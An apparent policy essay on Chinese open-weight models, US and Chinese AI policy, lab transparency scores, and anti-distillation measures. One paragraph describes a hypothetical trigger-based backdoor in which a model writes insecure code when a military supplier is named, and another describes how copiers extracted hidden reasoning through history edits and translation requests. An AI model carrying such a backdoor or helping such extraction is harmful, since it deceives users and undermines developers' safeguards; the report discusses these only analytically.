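In April, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, according to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released their findings on November 20.

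They compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a House committee warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee argued that AI models would be even harder to trace, since companies can alter them, rename them and build them into other products.

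Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending records would not show how widely American businesses use these models.

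The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees agreed that this greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. A Chinese developer also can't switch off a copy that Airbnb already has. But Airbnb could still come to depend on Alibaba for newer versions, and a model might contain flaws that Airbnb hasn't found.

The committees warned that ordinary tests might miss differences in how Chinese models behave. For example, a model could almost always write secure programs but leave a weakness when a request mentioned a particular military supplier, and a tester who never mentioned that supplier would see nothing wrong. That possibility is a reason for more thorough testing, but it doesn't show that any Chinese developer has hidden such behavior in a model.

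*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarized the committees' 12 recommendations. The committees wanted the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers would know what they were using. An airline could then learn that its customer service software relied on Qwen, even if the supplier had renamed the model.

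They also called for an American open-weight initiative, because they found that the United States had no open model that matched Chinese ones on price and performance. The White House had endorsed open models 16 months earlier, but that had not been enough to produce a competitive one. A lab that can charge for its best model gives up revenue by publishing it, so the government would probably have to pay for the training or promise to buy related services.

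If Congress barred Chinese models from a large share of the market before American alternatives existed, many customers would have to buy from closed labs, which is the outcome Sacks feared. If it built the alternatives first, some companies might switch to them without a ban.

### Beijing's support for openness, and its limits

The Chinese government has encouraged labs to publish. The House committees reported that China's cabinet, the State Council, had directed the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They saw this as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

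Beijing also had practical reasons for favoring openness. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe it as a response to China's shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders think has left the country about two years behind the United States. Foreign users who download a model run it on their own chips, so the developer needs fewer. Wide adoption also brings improvements that attract more users, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

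Official support was only one reason for the success of Chinese open models, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warned that this support might not continue. Some labs had already become less open for commercial reasons. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* recounts an April 2026 ChinaTalk report that several labs were keeping their newest weights private. ChinaTalk concluded that labs could not afford to keep giving away expensive models. Other developers still published weights but began requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

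Government pressure to restrict access became public in July. Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributed the talks to growing concern about the models' hacking abilities. In a speech to an AI conference in Shanghai on July 17, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source, but also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

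The talks did not immediately stop open releases. Moonshot published K3's weights, and Zhipu, which had attended the meeting, published GLM-5.3's after a two-week delay. No public evidence shows that officials asked for the delay. In August, Webster noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that open releases had continued even though observers had been predicting a forced move to closed models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

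Cheung and Wang expected a three-tier system in which labs could publish basic models freely, the most advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. On October 16 the Chinese government proposed export controls that partly fit this prediction. They covered 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) described the strictest category.

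| Technology or type of access | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data | Export prohibited |
| Core technology of AI agents serving defense, core government work or key information infrastructure | Export prohibited |
| Models containing restricted technology that companies deploy abroad | Covered by the controls |
| Exports of open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
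| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Foreign use through APIs, websites and apps | Exempt |

The draft could affect new open models but seems not to affect existing ones. A lab might need a license before first publishing a model that contains restricted technology, although a simplified procedure might make the license easy to get. The ministry took comments until November 15. It said the revision was routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

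China's draft rules would be almost the opposite of the US framework, which provides for review of closed models and exempts open ones. The draft exempts paid services and could require a license for publication. This would give Chinese labs a reason to keep their weights private and sell access instead, which would also bring in more revenue. If more of them close their models, it will be difficult to tell how much of the change is due to the rules and how much to commercial motives.

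In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, Vivek Chilukuri of the American security think tank CNAS described the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski had recommended open-weight models as protection against losing access to American models, but warned that this protection was more vulnerable to political decisions than people assumed. A country that has downloaded K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but may not get the next model.

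## From 2023 to 2026, who decides which technical details are published

Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of some of China's best models, but *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave them only 26 and 32 out of 100 for transparency. IBM, which also publishes weights, scored 95. The index is the latest edition of a survey that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs with researchers elsewhere.

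### How the index scores companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores one leading model from each company, with one point for each of 100 kinds of information the company could disclose. Of these points, 34 are for the resources behind the model (such as data, computing power and training methods), 30 are for the model and its release, and 36 are for what happens once people use it. Two researchers score every item separately, and the company can then correct the record or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average in 2025.

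| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | OpenAI's score | OpenAI model scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 48 | GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 49 | GPT-4 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 35 | o3 |

Of the six companies in all three editions, OpenAI ranked second in 2023 and fifth in 2025. It got at most 3 of the 34 points for resources in 2025 and none for basic information such as the model's size and architecture. Nearly all its points came from subjects like risk testing and rules for users.

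Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the item-by-item record of GPT-4's scores, shows how little a company could disclose and still earn a point. OpenAI earned one point for disclosing that Microsoft owned the computers and another for describing how it had removed some sexual text from the training data. It earned none for the amount of data, the data sources, the computing power or the number of chips. For most of these, the scorers quoted the sentence in the GPT-4 report that gave competition and safety as reasons for secrecy.

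The 17-point fall in the average between 2024 and 2025 probably overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items, kept only 9 unchanged, and made several stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but by 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

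The rise in 2024 is also hard to interpret because the researchers began asking companies that year to submit their own reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) says that 14 of the 19 companies contacted did so, and that their reports contained new information on about 17 items per company. In 2025 only 7 of 23 companies agreed to submit a report. Still, some of the later decline came from companies disclosing less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was one of the highest.

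The index also gives every item the same weight, so disclosing a chart of the company's staff counts as much as disclosing the model's architecture. Because the index covers only one model per company, OpenAI got no credit for disclosing the size, architecture and computing power of its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

The scores don't show why a company withheld something, but comparing companies helps. IBM and xAI are both American, yet IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, a gap too large to be explained by government pressure on the whole American industry. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points for resources as the other nine, which may be because business customers ask more questions about what they are buying. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to how much each company values transparency.

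### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.6

In its June 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave scores for programming, biology and hacking, described several layers of safeguards, and listed prices. The most capable version, Sol, cost $5 for every million tokens (words or fragments of words) a customer sent and $30 for every million it produced, about five times as much as the cheapest version, Luna. The announcement doesn't give the models' size, architecture, training data or training computation.

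OpenAI did disclose one computing figure, the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip spent automatically searching for ways around the model's safeguards. It did not disclose how much computing it used to train the model. Publishing a figure for safety testing makes a company look careful and reveals little to rivals about how to build the model.

### Google DeepMind delays its papers

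The clearest case of a lab withholding details for commercial reasons is Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder to publish research. Under the new rules, it held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others.

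In 2017, Google researchers published a paper introducing the transformer, the network design that OpenAI later used for every GPT model. One DeepMind scientist told the newspaper that he couldn't imagine the lab publishing that paper now. DeepMind replied that its new policies still let its teams contribute to research.

Google's reported reluctance to publish unflattering results is more troubling than the six-month delay in publication. The delay gives Google a head start, but everyone can still learn from the work eventually. Suppressing a poor result withholds nothing that rivals could build with, and it gives customers and researchers too favorable a view of the model.

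### Hidden reasoning and the effort to stop copying

Labs also withhold part of what their models write. The reasoning a model writes out while solving a problem is valuable to anyone who wants to train a copy of the model. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of this reasoning. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the model's reasoning without first training it to be presentable.

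Anthropic has published more about the threat of distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it reported that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that such copying produces capable models without the original's safeguards.

In October Anthropic described its countermeasures in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, the company had tested how much the hidden reasoning text helps in training a copy. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while a model trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries therefore make copying less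 effective, but the resulting model was still good at programming. The article doesn't give the model's score before this training, so it's unclear how much of its ability came from Claude.

Anthropic stopped new API customers from editing the conversation history with some models, because copiers had used such edits to extract the protected reasoning. It added classifiers to catch other methods, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. It also set lower usage limits for accounts that kept trying to extract it, and resumed charging for blocked requests.

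Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that copiers extracted between a tenth and a hundredth as much reasoning as before. Anthropic called its evidence early, and the company can count only the copying it detects.

Some honest customers had to rewrite their software, and the classifier wrongly blocks up to one legitimate request in a thousand, which the customer still pays for. Anthropic also lost revenue, since copiers had been paying for trillions of tokens. This loss is some evidence that its stated concern about safety is sincere, although a company might also give up some sales to keep a competitor from catching up.

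These measures suited officials, who had accused Chinese labs of theft, but the labs seem to have pressured Washington at least as much as Washington pressured them. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning before DeepSeek's R1 made copying a prominent political issue, and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly urged the government to act against distillation.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

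An outside team can sometimes examine secrets that a lab won't publish. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed surveys, computing and staffing data, and internal results from released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

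METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the team analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report quotes the company's stated aim of protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on the removed evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

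Anthropic withholds technical details partly for safety. A company worried that AI is advancing too fast has good reason not to publish information that would speed it up. But the same information would also help its competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it withholds some information because malicious people could use it and some because it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

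The assessment gives a wide range for how much Anthropic's research has sped up, from barely at all to nearly three times as fast, and readers have little means of narrowing it. People are nonetheless drawing large conclusions from the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a simple extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, but more researchers could have tried to interpret it.

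The redactions may reflect the subject of this study, since evidence about what makes research faster is closer to a lab's trade secrets than evidence about whether its agents misbehave. Earlier in the year, METR had examined the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

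Even with the redactions, METR's access had some value for the public. Anthropic had published a risk report in August, and METR read a private version of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the public version would have struggled to make that case.

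Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that giving evaluators private access to the evidence is not enough. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them, but there is no agreed way to measure whether people might lose control of an AI system. If only a few evaluators see the evidence, she argued, other researchers can't help develop the methods that safety standards would need.

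The government has encouraged this kind of limited disclosure, in which labs show more to some outsiders but not to everyone. Anthropic wrote that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Whether officials have asked labs to omit details

When OpenAI disclosed the government's request to limit access to GPT-5.6, it mentioned no request to leave out technical information. Anthropic didn't attribute its redactions or its hidden reasoning to the government either. This is limited evidence that the government made no such requests, because a request could be private, and a lab couldn't freely discuss one that involved classified information.

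Government secrecy has affected at least one system card, the report a lab publishes on a model's tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, tests Anthropic's models for whether they could help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't publish the results. The agency gives even Anthropic only general findings and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. This secrecy covers the government's tests, not how Anthropic built the model.

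The classified hacking test that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could have a similar effect. A lab might be able to publish its scores on every public hacking test but not the score that led officials to review its model.

Biology offers an example of a request to remove methods from papers. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to omit key details from two papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. The board worried that someone would use the methods to start a pandemic. The request was public, and scientists argued about it for months. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publication, and both papers appeared with their methods.

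Officials have less need to ask this of a frontier lab. The bird flu researchers wanted to publish their methods, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have commercial reasons to keep their most valuable methods secret. The government could still want to suppress a paper from a university, or from a lab that explains its training, as DeepSeek does. But it would have much less influence over a Chinese lab, and it has little legal power to stop an American one from publishing research.

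### Laws that require disclosure

Legislators have mostly pushed labs to disclose more. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose the kinds of technical details that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, but most of them go to regulators rather than the public. California and New York have focused on safety.

| Requirement | Who sees the information | What the developer may leave out | Status in December 2026 |
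|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation: size, architecture, training method, data, computing power and energy use | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing required, but officials must protect trade secrets | Applied since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, summary of training data | The public | Technical detail that would reveal trade secrets | Applied since August 2025, with two more years for older models |
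| California's SB 53: a safety plan, and a report on each new frontier model | The public | Trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act: a similar safety plan and reports of serious incidents | The public for the plan, the state for incidents | Trade secrets and sensitive security information | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

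The EU exempts many open-source models from the documentation requirement, but not those it considers powerful enough to pose "systemic risk." It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. All developers must publish the summary of training data. They must name large public datasets and list the websites that supplied the most text, but they don't have to identify each work. An author could therefore learn that a developer had copied a particular website, but not whether her article was in the training data.

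Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine these developers from August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. If a company redacts a published document, it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't require companies to publish a model's size, training data or computing power, so a lab can comply and still keep nearly all its technical details secret.

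Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Unlike SB 53, it has no general exemption for trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away valuable information.

The same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. This was documented federal pressure against mandatory disclosure, though Trump's stated aims were to protect free speech and prevent a patchwork of state rules. It protected labs that wanted to withhold information but did not stop any lab from publishing voluntarily.

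It is too early to know how much these laws will change. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act scored slightly higher on the 2025 index, but Wan and colleagues found that most of the difference came from fuller information about subjects such as usage policies. The researchers finished that edition before California's law took effect.

### What secrecy costs and what it protects

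A lab that publishes a training method may lose part of its lead, because the method can save competitors months of experiments. Competitors would gain almost nothing from learning how much the people who prepared the data were paid or how much carbon the training emitted. OpenAI withheld both figures for GPT-4, which mainly hurt researchers who study working conditions and the environment.

Training data is a harder case because it is useful both to rivals and to people checking a lab's claims. If a test's questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect only memorized answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A lab could publish the amount of overlap without publishing the data, so protecting trade secrets is a poor excuse for withholding that figure.

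Keeping methods secret may also delay rivals less than labs hope. OpenAI didn't disclose how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying its models' outputs, and DeepSeek may have started work before o1 appeared, so the episode doesn't show how long it would take to rediscover the method. But academic researchers who wanted to know how to train such a model had to learn it from DeepSeek.

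Confidential access, as under the EU's rules or METR's agreement with Anthropic, lets someone check a lab's claims without revealing technical details to its rivals. It is a good way to detect a dangerous model or a false statement. It helps science much less, because science depends on whether people the lab didn't choose can repeat the work and find mistakes.

Labs could reduce that harm by setting publication dates, as DeepMind reportedly did with its six-month delay. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's technical details, it set no date for releasing them. Free models have since overtaken GPT-4, so competitors have little use for those details, but researchers could still use them to study how a model's size and training data affect what it can do.
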